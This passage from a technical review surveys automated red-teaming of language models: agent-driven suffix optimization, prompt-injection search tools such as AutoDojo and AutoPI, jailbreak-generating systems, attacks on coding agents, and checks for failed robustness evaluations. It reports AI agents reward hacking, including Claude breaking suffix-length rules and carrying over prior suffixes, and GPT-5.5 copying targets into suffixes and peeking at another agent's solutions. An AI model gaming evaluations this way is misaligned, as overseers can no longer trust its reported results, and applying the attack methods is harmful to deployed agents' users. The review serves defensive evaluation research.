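Version 6 made the biggest difference. ADC was designed to be used on its own and LSGM was designed for GCG, but together they worked far better on Qwen than either did in its published form. With six copies, an ADC step uses about a twentieth as much compute as a GCG step, so the attack can take thousands of steps within the budget.

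Version 19 performed terribly by itself, but its idea was useful for tuning. With $K$ copies and an averaged loss, each copy's gradient is

$$\nabla_{x_k}\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}(x_j) = \frac{1}{K}\nabla\mathcal{L}(x_k).$$

Averaging the losses over $K$ copies introduces a factor of $1/K$, so adding copies makes every copy's steps smaller. Summing the losses removes this factor, so the agent can change the number of copies without adjusting the learning rate. Panfilov and colleagues note that the two forms are equivalent if the learning rate is rescaled. Version 26 was therefore almost the same algorithm as version 6 but easier to tune, and most of the improvement from 0.54 to 0.12 came from better settings.

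Claude's more original ideas came later and helped less in this run. Version 86 randomly changes tokens in any copy that has stopped improving, and its best variant reached a loss of 0.37. Version 90 also returns to the best earlier state before making these changes, and reached 0.90. Several other ideas had losses above 10. But in the second safeguard run, random changes of this kind were part of the winning algorithm. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly recombined and tuned existing methods, a conclusion that leaves open whether doing so counts as insight.

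### The starting library and the choice of agent

To see how much the agents relied on earlier work, Panfilov and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with only GCG in the library. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the original library, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 6.03, compared with 1.06. With only GCG, Claude did worse than Optuna did by tuning I-GCG.

Both agents had internet access, so even this did not test whether they could invent a method from scratch. Claude found a published method called Probe Sampling and downloaded a small Qwen model to use as its surrogate. GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted GCG's settings. Having the methods ready to run, together with their scores, seems to help an agent much more than being able to look them up.

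They also compared four agents that had the full library, again on Qwen:

| Agent | Loss on development targets | Loss on held-out targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GPT-5.5, using a shortcut | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| I-GCG with LSGM, tuned by Optuna | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| I-GCG with LSGM, untuned | 3.78 | 4.02 |

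The choice of agent matters, since GLM-5.1 did worse than automatic tuning. GPT-5.5's advantage over tuning on held-out targets is small compared with the variation between targets. The agents also ran in different coding tools, so the table doesn't compare the language models alone.

Kimi K2.6 independently arrived at the same combination as Claude, ADC with LSGM, and changed only the settings. Its attack also succeeded on every test case for the larger Meta-SecAlign model, and on 92% for the smaller one. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this combination may be a local optimum, meaning that small changes can't improve it even though a better solution exists. Both agents started from the same library and scores, so it is not very surprising that they chose the same pair.

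### Reward hacking and a shortcut that passed the held-out test

In the first safeguard run, Claude ran out of real improvements after about 95 of its 189 versions and turned to reward hacking for the rest of the run. It made the suffix longer than the rules allowed, searched for lucky random starting points, and began each attack from the best suffix of the previous one, which effectively gave it an unlimited budget. Eventually it tried every swap of two tokens. The loss on the development query fell from 1.19 to 0.03.

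Versions that relied on a lucky starting point or a suffix carried over from earlier attacks had no real advantage on the 40 held-out test queries. Such a starting point or suffix helps only with the query that produced it, and the development set contained a single query.

GPT-5.5 found a different shortcut within eight attempts at the random-target task. The ten-token target fit in the 15-token suffix, so its method copied the target into the starting suffix. Language models readily repeat text they have just read, so this lowers the loss without improving the optimizer. Panfilov and colleagues considered the trick valid but unintended. They told the agent to stop using it and left the result out of their main comparison.

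Testing on held-out targets could not expose this shortcut, because a program can copy a new random sequence as easily as an old one. The shortcut version's held-out loss of 0.04 was the lowest of any agent's. But the shortcut did not carry over to a different task. Against Meta-SecAlign, the shortcut version did worse than the best Optuna-tuned method, while GPT-5.5's best version without the shortcut reached 92% on the larger model. Held-out testing reveals tricks that depend on particular examples, but a trick that exploits the task itself may show up only when the task changes or someone reads the code.

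In the run with only GCG in the library, GPT-5.5 found that a Claude run was using the same GPUs, looked up Claude's solutions and tried to build on them. Panfilov and colleagues stopped the run and restarted it from an earlier point. Using Claude's solutions would have spoiled the comparison between the agents and made GPT-5.5 look less dependent on the library than it was.

### Running the loop against a new defense

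Panfilov and colleagues propose such loops as a minimum test for new defenses, but their prompt-injection result came from algorithms developed on other models. In *Heads of Security*, Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the loop directly against a defense they had designed. This is an early test of the idea but not an independent replication, because they were testing their own defense and five of Claudini's six authors also worked on *Heads of Security*.

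The defense, also called Heads of Security (HoS), changes how a language model divides its attention between the user's instructions and untrusted data such as web pages. Each attention head has a learned factor between 0 and 1 that scales its attention to untrusted text. These factors can block untrusted text from the heads used to follow instructions while leaving it available to other heads.

Shilov and colleagues started with Claudini's best attack and had GPT-5.6 Sol improve it for 50 rounds against GPT-OSS-20B with HoS, using six development examples. They selected version 38, which succeeded on three of the six, and ran it on 100 examples from each of two prompt-injection benchmarks, with up to $10^{17}$ FLOPs per example. The table shows how much computation it needed to reach an ASR of 50%.

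| Benchmark | No defense or SecAlign (FLOPs) | HoS (FLOPs) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | $2.2$ to $2.3 \times 10^{16}$ | $6 \times 10^{16}$ | 2.6 to 2.7 times |
| InjecAgent | $0.85$ to $0.95 \times 10^{16}$ | $3.0 \times 10^{16}$ | 3.2 to 3.6 times |

HoS makes this attack take about three times as much effort but doesn't stop it. SecAlign, the training method behind Meta-SecAlign, hardly increases the effort at all. The comparison could understate HoS's advantage, because the agent developed the attack only against HoS, and a version made for the other models might break them with less effort. It could also overstate the advantage, because 50 rounds on six examples is a short search, and a longer one might find an easier way to break HoS.

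HoS looked much stronger against a different adaptive attack. Shilov and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train language models to write injections without access to the target's weights. On the same InjecAgent examples, the best of these attackers reached only 10% against HoS, compared with 85% against SecAlign. The attacker that reached 10% was trained on SecAlign, while the one trained on HoS reached 3%. Shilov and colleagues think the attacker trained on HoS probably had too few successes to learn from, since only 3.2% of its attempts worked during training. The token-forcing loss gives an optimizer feedback even when every attempt fails, but it requires access to the model's weights.

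## Agents that adapt attacks to language-model defenses

Most attackers can only query a language model, so they have no token-forcing loss to optimize and often learn only that an attempt failed. Several recent systems make up for this by having a second language model read the record of earlier attempts and write the next one. The narrowest of these systems revise the wording of a single attack, others pick and combine techniques from a library, and the broadest let a coding agent rewrite the program that generates the attacks.

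Attacking agents also need a way to tell whether an attack worked. For prompt injection, a program can often check the environment, for example to see whether the targeted agent sent money to the attacker's account. For jailbreaks, another language model usually judges whether the reply is harmful, so its mistakes affect the result.

### Rewriting a single injection

AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, gives an agent tasks in simulated environments such as a bank account and hides an injection in the data it reads. The standard injection is a fixed text that people wrote by hand. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, replaced it with a search that adapts to the agent and its defense:

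1. Test a few published injections on the defended agent and rank them by how often they succeed.
2. Have a language model, the optimizer, read the ranking and suggest why some attempts did better and what kind of defense might be running.
3. Have the optimizer write one new injection, usually by changing a leading entry or combining two.
4. Test the new injection, add it to the ranking and return to step 2.
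5. After six rounds, return the best new injection.

Step 2 is an attempt at the diagnosis that A3 leaves out. The optimizer has information about which general types of defense exist, but not which one it faces, and its only feedback is how often each injection succeeded.

AutoDojo scores each injection by trying it in every user task that reads the same piece of data and counting the successes. With ten such tasks, the score ranges from 0 to 10, whereas a single attempt shows only success or failure. The finer score helps the optimizer tell a reliable injection from one that succeeded by chance.

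Ma and colleagues tested ten defenses. Some change the prompt, for example by putting markers around untrusted text. Others filter out text that looks like an injection, and system-level defenses limit what the agent can do. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for four of the ten on 389 test cases, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent.

| Defense | Type | Fixed injection (%) | AutoDojo (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
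| PIGuard | filter | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| ProtectAI | filter | 7.2 | 15.4 |
| DataFilter | filter | 12.6 | 33.4 |
| DRIFT | system-level | 2.6 | 6.4 |

PIGuard scores each sentence and removes those that look like injected instructions. In one run that Ma and colleagues traced, AutoDojo presented the attacker's goal as ordinary data, without any explicit instruction, and the filter let all of it through. Two other system-level defenses, CaMeL and ROPE, check where the values in a tool call came from, so rephrasing the injection doesn't help the attacker as long as their rules are correct. But on four of the five models tested, CaMeL reduced the agent's success on ordinary tasks more than any other defense.

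The size of the effect depends on the agent's model. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, AutoDojo raised the ASR against PIGuard only from 0.0% to 4.6%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed injection succeeded in 0.3% of cases even with no defense, so any defense would have appeared highly effective. On weakly defended agents, AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed injection, because Ma and colleagues require its final injection to differ from all of its starting injections.

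More rounds raised ASR slightly against PIGuard, from 26.0% after two rounds to 28.0% after six and 30.8% after twelve. But ASR fell to 23.4% when Ma and colleagues gave the optimizer the reason each injection had failed, along with PIGuard's internal scores. The optimizer focused on getting past the filter, and its injections became worse at steering the agent. Attacks on the *Odds are Odd* detector faced a similar conflict.

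AutoDojo beat four earlier adaptive attacks on most defenses when given the same number of agent runs. Two of the earlier attacks train an attacker by reinforcement learning. Even when those two used their full published training budgets, AutoDojo remained the strongest attack against eight defenses.

### Covering more techniques

A search that builds on whatever works tends to settle on a few techniques, so its failure to break a defense is weak evidence that the defense resists other techniques. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) proposes a coverage measure for prompt injection, similar to code coverage in fuzzing. It counts how many techniques and sub-techniques have produced at least one successful injection, using PIATLAS, a published taxonomy that sorts injections by how they are constructed into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

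Their tool, AutoPI, also uses the taxonomy to search for attacks. It first tries AgentDojo's fixed injection. A language model then writes one injection for each sub-technique and, if all fail, three variants of each. A judge model reads the transcripts of failed attempts and suggests reasons for the failure, but the benchmark's program determines whether an attack succeeded. The search stops at the first success or after $1 + 132 + 3 \times 132 = 529$ attempts. A second strategy skips the taxonomy and only refines the fixed injection.

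The table shows results on 949 AgentDojo scenarios with Qwen3.6-35B as the agent and no added defense.

| Strategy | Maximum attempts per scenario | ASR (%) | Techniques that succeeded (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed injection | 1 | 10.4 | 5 |
| One injection per sub-technique | 133 | 24.4 | 26 |
| The same, with three variants of each failure | 529 | 42.9 | 31 |
| Refining the fixed injection | 601 | 68.2 | 20 |

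The strategy with the highest attack success rate started from a good handmade attack and used far fewer techniques than the full sweep. Its advantage depends on that starting point. On another benchmark, IPI Arena, the same handmade injection broke none of the 41 scenarios when left unchanged. Refining it broke 12, while the full sweep broke 14 with the same number of attempts.

On the three AgentDojo environments that AutoDojo supports, AutoDojo reached 62.2%, while AutoPI reached 73.6% with its sweep and 86.9% with its refinement strategy. However, AutoPI's task is easier because its attacker is given the user's request and writes a separate injection for each scenario. AutoDojo's attacker has to write one injection for many unknown requests. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning scored higher than both, at 96.9%.

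Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, AutoPI's sweep broke 6 of 97 scenarios, and the fixed injection alone broke 4. Damianakis and Psounis report that AutoPI's attack success rate on this model is 20% to 50% higher than other adaptive attackers', but the difference is only one or two scenarios.

The coverage figures favor AutoPI somewhat because it builds its attacks from the taxonomy that defines the score. When Damianakis and Psounis compared equal numbers of successful injections, the sweep's lead over the best competitor shrank to 22.9 techniques versus 20.4. The taxonomy also contains only techniques that people have already described, so full coverage would not rule out new ones.

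### Keeping the library up to date

At the next level, a search combines existing techniques. For example, the system by Zymet and colleagues learns to choose from about 13,000 jailbreak tactics. Like A3, it is limited by its library, and researchers publish new jailbreaks faster than anyone adds them to test suites by hand.

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates this step by turning papers about jailbreaks into code for a shared test framework. One language model extracts a plan from the paper, and a second writes the code. A third compares the code with the plan line by line and sends it back if anything is missing or different. The system then runs the attack under the paper's conditions and compares its success rate with the one reported in the paper.

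On 30 attacks, this took an average of 28 minutes each. The reproduced ASR averaged only 0.26 percentage points above the published one, largely because high and low results cancelled out. Individual results differed from the published ones by 5.7 points on average, ranging from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. The 0.26-point average is also biased slightly upwards, because the system retries an attack that falls more than ten points short but not one that scores too high.

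On five attacks, having the original code as well as the paper raised the system's average ASR from 66.5% to 86.3%, compared with the 77.0% reported in the papers. For the eight attacks without usable code, its results averaged about 4.5 points below the published ones. These attacks are still much easier to reproduce than the defenses in AutoAdvExBench, because most consist of prompt templates and some code that sends them to a model.

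Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models. GPT-OSS-120B was the most robust, with an average attack success rate of 9.1%, and 15 of the attacks never succeeded on it. But one attack succeeded 82% of the time, and an evaluator with a smaller set of attacks could easily have missed it.

### Rewriting the attack program

Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, let a coding agent change how the attacks are made. Their system, AutoRISE, follows the same autoresearch pattern as Claudini, but it searches for jailbreaks and needs no access to the target's weights. In each round, the agent edits a Python program that generates jailbreak prompts. The program runs against the target models for five minutes, and three judge models from different companies vote on each reply. The agent keeps the edit if it improves the score

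$$S = 0.6\,r + 0.1\,(d + n + c + t)$$

and otherwise undoes it. Here $r$ is the share of attempts that succeed, $d$ measures how much the prompts differ from one another, and $n$ is the share that differ from recent rounds. The last two terms measure how many categories of harm ($c$) and target models ($t$) the attacks cover. The agent also sees the success rate of each technique and the judges' reasons, and it keeps notes between rounds.

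To test whether the larger search space helps, Gautam and colleagues ran 30 rounds against GPT-4.1 with three levels of access:

| What the agent could change | Highest ASR in any round (%) | Average ASR in rounds 18–30 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 55 | 46 |
| Settings and a library of prompt templates | 83 | 64 |
| The whole program | 85 | 79 |

Access to the whole program hardly raised the highest ASR but made the later rounds more consistent. The scoring rule may have contributed, because it rewards novelty and a new template counted as novel for only a round or two. The results also appear to come from one run per level on a single model, so some of the difference could be chance. With full access, the agent mainly wrote routines that combine two or more of its starting techniques, much as Claudini's agents combined published optimizers.

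Gautam and colleagues collected successful prompts into two sets of 200 and tested them on 11 models with no added defense. The first set came from 36 rounds against four moderately robust models. On five models that the search had not used, this set had an average attack success rate of 40.0%, compared with 23.0% for the best of eight existing prompt collections. One of the five, GPT-4.1-mini, is closely related to a model that the search had attacked. Excluding it lowers the averages to 28.0% and 19.5%, which halves the lead.

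The second set came from 150 rounds against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The starting techniques succeeded only 1% to 2% of the time, and the agent made progress only after it added a cipher for one model and long series of examples for the other. The finished set reached 12.2% on GPT-5.4 and 26.8% on o4-mini, compared with 1.4% and 11.0% for the best existing collections. The agent's instructions included a list of techniques and hints for attacking such models, so these additions may have come from there.

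### Storing explanations of attacks

When a stored attack stops working, testers can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack no longer fits the situation. In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) therefore store explanations of why attacks work. Their system, AHA, runs an autoresearch loop against two deployed coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each with three language models. Before AHA writes an attack, it must record a hypothesis about why the agent will fail and what result would refute it. It keeps an explanation only after at least three confirmations, and every ten rounds a separate agent checks the collection for weak hypotheses and reward hacking.

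The final test uses new tasks from three benchmarks and allows one attack per task, with no feedback. AHA's average ASR was 47.0%. The best of the five competing searches, a version of AutoRISE, reached 32.8%, below the 37.0% for the benchmarks' own fixed attacks. On one of the three benchmarks, the fixed attacks did slightly better than AHA. The test puts adaptive methods at a disadvantage because they can reuse earlier findings but can no longer adapt. AHA ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the competing methods used Qwen-3.7-Max to generate attacks during their searches, so part of AHA's lead may come from better models.

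Removing the agent that checks the collection lowered ASR during the search only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered ASR on the new tasks by 17.8 points. As with Claudini's single development query, success during the search predicted later performance poorly.

Each explanation describes the condition that makes an attack possible, so it gives developers something to fix, much as a crashing input does in fuzzing. Fixes based on these conditions lowered the attack success rate on one benchmark by 41.1 points.

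### Why text is harder than images

Text lacks the small steps that a gradient attack needs, and it has no good equivalent of the bound $\varepsilon$. As Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) point out in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, two texts can have the same meaning even if their numerical representations are far apart. An attacker can rewrite a whole paragraph without changing its purpose, so there is no clear limit on which attacks an evaluation has to consider. This also makes a defense harder to train. Liu and colleagues trained their detector on paraphrased injections, but not on attacks from an existing adaptive benchmark, because they expected the detector to overfit to those attacks.

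Failures are also harder to interpret, because an agent too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions will look robust. Ma and colleagues left out one of AgentDojo's four environments because the agent completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of cases. Damianakis and Psounis gave the model the attacker's tasks as ordinary user requests to see which ones it could do.

Even a reliable check can count an attack as a success when it does no real harm. In the banking run that Ma and colleagues traced, the agent paid the attacker 0.01 in the account's currency, and the benchmark counted the payment as a full success. The payment shows that the attacker could control the agent, but not that the agent would have sent a large sum.

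### How a judge's errors add up

A judge model can miss a real success or report a false one, and repeated attempts make false successes the bigger problem. After a missed success, the search continues and may find another. After a false one, it stops, and the evaluator records that the attack worked. Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless replies and its errors are independent. The probability that a perfectly safe model appears broken within $k$ attempts is then

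$$1 - (1-f)^k .$$

| False-positive rate | 1 attempt (%) | 10 attempts (%) | 50 attempts (%) | 100 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 9.6 | 39.5 | 63.4 |
| 3.6% | 3.6 | 30.7 | 84.0 | 97.4 |
| 11.5% | 11.5 | 70.5 | 99.8 | over 99.9 |

The last two rates are realistic. Gautam and colleagues compared their three-judge vote with human labels on 1,100 replies from three datasets. Their reported accuracy, precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 3.6% on two of the datasets and 11.5% on the third. The scoring instructions they tried first had implied rates of roughly 10%, 51% and 66%, because the judges often counted a reply as harmful when it merely discussed a harmful topic. A search guided by those judges could have raised its score without producing any harmful replies.

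In practice, the judges' error rates also depend on the type of reply. Judges seldom misclassify a flat refusal as compliance. Five of the eight existing prompt collections scored 0.0% on GPT-5.2, which would be very unlikely if the judges wrongly flagged 3.6% of its replies. Replies that appear to cooperate but contain nothing useful are harder to judge. A search that keeps whatever the judges score highly will tend to produce more of these replies, so the false-positive rate may rise as the search goes on.

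False positives matter most for robust models, where real successes are rare. If 1% of attempts truly succeed and the judge wrongly counts 3.6% of the failures as successes, almost four out of five reported successes are false.

Voting helps if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each independently flagged 10% of harmless replies, a majority would flag only 2.8%. But the 3.6% and 11.5% rates already come from a majority vote, so voting doesn't solve the problem. Repeating the attack is another check. When Gautam and colleagues reran prompts that had succeeded, only about 29% worked again on GPT-5.4 and 43% on o4-mini. They attribute this to randomness in the models' replies, though false positives would produce the same pattern.

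A more direct check is to have a person read each reply that was reported as a success. If the search stops at the first success, the person reads at most one reply per request, even when the search took hundreds of attempts.

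## Tests that show when an automated evaluation has failed

When an attack finds no adversarial example, there may be none within the bound, or the attack may be too weak to find one. Both cases count equally toward robust accuracy, which is the only number most automated tools report.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare a defense evaluation to a mathematical proof, because the evaluation has to rule out every possible attack. A reader can reject a proof by finding a mistake in it, without proving the opposite. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that critics should likewise be able to reject an evaluation by showing that its attack was too weak, without first breaking the defense.

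### Simple checks and AutoAttack's warnings

Some combinations of results are impossible, or at least very suspicious, if an attack works properly. The 2019 checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* includes several checks of this kind:

- More steps should not make an attack weaker, and at some point doubling them should stop making it stronger. On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though some cases have needed a million.
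- A larger perturbation bound should never lower the success rate, and an attack with no bound should always succeed. If every pixel can change by half of its range, the attacker can turn any image into the same solid gray, so no classifier can do better than guessing.
- A gradient attack should break nearly every image that a gradient-free attack breaks.
- An attack on a randomized defense should succeed once the defense uses the same random draw every time.
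- A new attack should succeed on models that are known to be weak, or that someone has deliberately built to be weak.

An evaluation should compare gradient and gradient-free attacks image by image, because the averages can look fine even when the gradient attack has failed. Suppose a gradient attack breaks 60 of 100 images and a gradient-free attack breaks 40, including 20 that the gradient attack missed. The defense is then probably masking its gradients, and its true robust accuracy is at most 20% instead of 40%.

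A failed check is good evidence that something is wrong with the attack, but passing every check proves little. According to the checklist, a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item. Researchers also kept making these mistakes after the checklist was published, since the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 had appeared after it.

According to a copy of AutoAttack's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, its developers added automatic checks in September 2021 for cases in which the standard version may not be suitable. For instance, AutoAttack now warns about random outputs and zero gradients. RobustBench also flags a model if its robust accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient attacks.

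These warnings are easy to overlook. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that its authors ran AutoAttack on a simple randomized ensemble without realizing that the attack can fail on such defenses. A program that reads only the final accuracy would always miss the warnings, so an automated evaluation should treat any run that produces one as failed.

### Indicators of Attack Failure

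Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, identified six ways gradient attacks fail and found a measurement for each. In their formulation, attacks minimize a loss, so a lower loss is better for the attacker.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
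| 2. Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at points very close to the image | Average over random draws or nearby points (EOT) |
| 3. Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example on the way but returned a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| 4. Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still made at least 1% of the total progress | Use more steps or larger ones |
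| 5. Transfer failure | The image fools the surrogate but not the real defense | Use a surrogate and a loss that cover the whole defense |
| 6. Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no perturbation bound | Change the loss |

Indicators 2 and 4 need a calculation. For the second, let $L_0$ be the loss at the image and $L_1,\dots,L_s$ the losses at $s=100$ random points within a tiny distance of it. The indicator triggers if

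$$V = \min\Big(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\;1\Big) \ge 0.1 .$$

Suppose the loss is 2.0 at the image and 1.5, 2.1 and 2.6 at three nearby points. The nearby losses differ from the loss at the image by 25%, 5% and 30%, an average of 20%, so the gradient at any one point is a poor guide to how the loss changes around it.

For the fourth, let $\hat{L}^{(i)}$ be the lowest loss that the attack has reached by step $i$ out of $n$. The indicator triggers if

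$$D = \frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)}-\hat{L}^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)}-\min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}} \ge 0.01 .$$

If this loss starts at 3.0, stands at 1.2 ten steps before the end and finishes at 1.0, the last ten steps produced 0.2 of the total improvement of 2.0, or 10%, so the attack should have continued. An attack stuck on a plateau also stops improving, so this indicator would not flag it, but the sixth indicator can.

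The order of the checks saves computation. The evaluator computes the first two indicators on a small random sample of images, because either problem would make a full run useless. After the full run, the evaluator computes the third, fourth and fifth indicators, applies the fixes, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and no indicator has triggered, the evaluator tries an unbounded attack.

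Silent success was a new finding and turned out to be common. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD implementations in the four most-used attack libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had already fooled the model. A few lines of code that store the best image fix this.

They tested the indicators on seven defenses, using 100 images for each. The table shows robust accuracy in percent. The two APGD columns differ only in the loss.

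| Defense | Indicators in the original evaluation | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | After the fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 1, 6 | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 2, 3, 4, 6 | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 2, 3, 4 | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 4, 6 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (one detector) | 4, 6 | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
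| JPEG compression with reverse sigmoid | 1, then 5 on a surrogate | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 4, 6 | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

At least one indicator triggered on the original evaluation of each of the seven defenses. None triggered on two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. But Pintor and colleagues chose most of the seven defenses because earlier work had shown that their evaluations were wrong. The results therefore show that the indicators detect known problems, but provide much less evidence that they would detect new ones.

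Running APGD with both losses and keeping the better result would have been enough for four of the defenses, but the other three needed the fixes. On k-Winners-Take-All, the fourth and sixth indicators were still active after the fixes, which correctly suggested that a stronger attack existed. Pintor and colleagues had averaged across 2,000 nearby points, a tenth as many as Tramèr and colleagues.

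The second indicator, which takes only about a hundred queries per image, might also have helped A3. A3 needed a much higher time limit to find an effective attack on one version of k-Winners-Take-All, and a warning about unstable predictions would have given the evaluator a reason to raise the limit.

The sixth indicator is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more recent defenses with no bound on the perturbation size, and it failed on at least two of ten test images for each. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. They were right about confidence-calibrated adversarial training, where the unbounded attack failed on all ten images and both A3 and the handmade attack broke much of the defense. The other five defenses use forms of adversarial training, and the unbounded attack failed on two to five images for each. Later searches have lowered the robust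 accuracy of such models by only tenths of a point, so an attack can evidently get stuck at very large perturbations and still give a good estimate of robust accuracy at 8/255.

Pintor and colleagues automated the detection of all six failures but not all the fixes. A program can increase the number of steps or keep the best image, but when the fifth or sixth indicator is triggered, someone usually has to work out what the defense does before choosing a new loss.

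### The binarization test

Zimmermann and colleagues test an attack by giving it a problem that certainly has a solution. They plant an adversarial example in a copy of the defended model and check whether the original attack finds it or another one. With their usual settings for CIFAR-10 and a bound of 8/255, it works like this:

1. Take a clean image and create 999 random variations that stay clearly inside the bound, with pixel changes of at most 7.6 on the 0–255 scale. These and the clean image get the label 0.
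2. Create one more variation in which every pixel changes by the full 8, randomly up or down. This is the planted example, and it gets the label 1.
3. Run all 1,001 images through the defended network without its last layer, and record the resulting features.
4. Train a new last layer, the readout, to separate label 0 from label 1. If it can't do so perfectly, skip this image.
5. Move the decision threshold 99.9% of the way from the closest image with label 0 to the planted one. If their scores are 2.0 and 5.0, for example, the threshold is 4.997.
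6. Run the original attack on this two-class model, starting from the clean image. It succeeds if it finds any image within the bound that gets the label 1.
7. Try random images within the bound as well, to see how easy the problem is.

The test changes only the readout, so anything that disrupts gradients in the rest of the network remains. Zimmermann and colleagues also scale the readout's scores to the range of the original logits, because very large or very small logits can by themselves make an attack fail. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. The researchers used 512 images and required a score of at least 0.95, which means at least 487 successes if the test skips no images.

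Sarkar and colleagues (2021) claimed a robust accuracy of 60.15% for their defense, and nobody had broken it. Its original attack scored 0.04, succeeding on only about 20 of the 512 images. This low score led Zimmermann and colleagues to a bug in the evaluation code. Some layers kept updating their internal statistics during the attack, which changed the model. With these layers frozen and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 1.0 and reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 1% or less.

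For a defense with a detector, the planted example also has to get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this test, because the detector may rarely reject anything in the new two-class problem. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an adversarial example that the detector rejects. A suitable attack passes both tests. The original attack on ML-LOO, another defense that nobody had re-evaluated, scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

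In total, eleven of the thirteen original evaluations failed the test. The other two passed even though they were flawed:

- In one, the attack worked but the evaluators had called it with the model's predicted labels instead of the true ones. On images that the model already got wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The test can't detect this because its two-class model never misclassifies the clean image.
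- In the other, random images succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack.

An attack can fail the test and still be useful. Four of the thirteen improved attacks failed it even though they broke their defenses. Stronger attacks on these four defenses may exist, or the test may have been too hard. All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the results don't show how often the test would reject a sound one.

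The evaluator chooses the settings that determine how hard the test is. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random images then succeed nearly as often, the attack has failed the test. On one defense, they compared three attacks that left robust accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As they moved the threshold closer to the planted example, the two weaker attacks succeeded less often, while the strongest still succeeded every time.

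Unlike the indicators, the test works with any attack, including those that use no gradients. But it doesn't identify the cause of a failure, and it needs a network with a replaceable last layer. Passing the test is necessary for a reliable evaluation but not sufficient, because it shows only that the attack can find one kind of weakness through the defended network.

### Distance from the best known attack

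In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measure how close an attack comes to the best result achieved by any tested attack. They ran 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, each with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and recorded the smallest successful perturbation each one found for every image. The reference attack $a^*$ takes the smallest of these values for each image.

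Let $A_a$ be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size for attack $a$, up to the size $\varepsilon_0$ at which the reference attack has broken every image. With $\rho$ for the accuracy on clean images, the optimality of $a$ is

$$\xi_a = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_a}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{a^*}} .$$

Suppose a model classifies four clean images correctly, and the smallest perturbations that break them are 1, 2, 3 and 4. An attack that needs 1, 2, 4 and 6 is perfect on the first two images and worse on the others. Here $\varepsilon_0 = 4$, and the area is the average perturbation with anything above 4 counted as 4. This gives 2.5 for the reference and 2.75 for the attack, so

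$$\xi_a = \frac{4-2.75}{4-2.5} \approx 0.83 .$$

An attack's global optimality is its average score over several models. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on CIFAR-10, a targeted form of APGD scored highest, at 97.6%. No attack reached 100%, which supports using several together.

The most useful result for automation is that implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. For $\ell_1$ perturbations on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code reached 90.9% and the ART library's version about 26%, because ART restarted the attack five times by default and used up the query budget. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations on ImageNet, the original code reached 39.1% and the AdvLib library's version 97%. These two versions used different losses by default. A search tool or an agent that imports the wrong version could reject a good attack because of a default setting.

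A high AttackBench score means only that an attack is close to the best of those tested. If a defense defeats all of them, an attack can score well by failing in the same way as the others. AttackBench also contains no gradient-free attacks. It is good for choosing and debugging a library of attacks, but it can't show that an evaluation of a new defense is adequate.

### Checks for language-model evaluations

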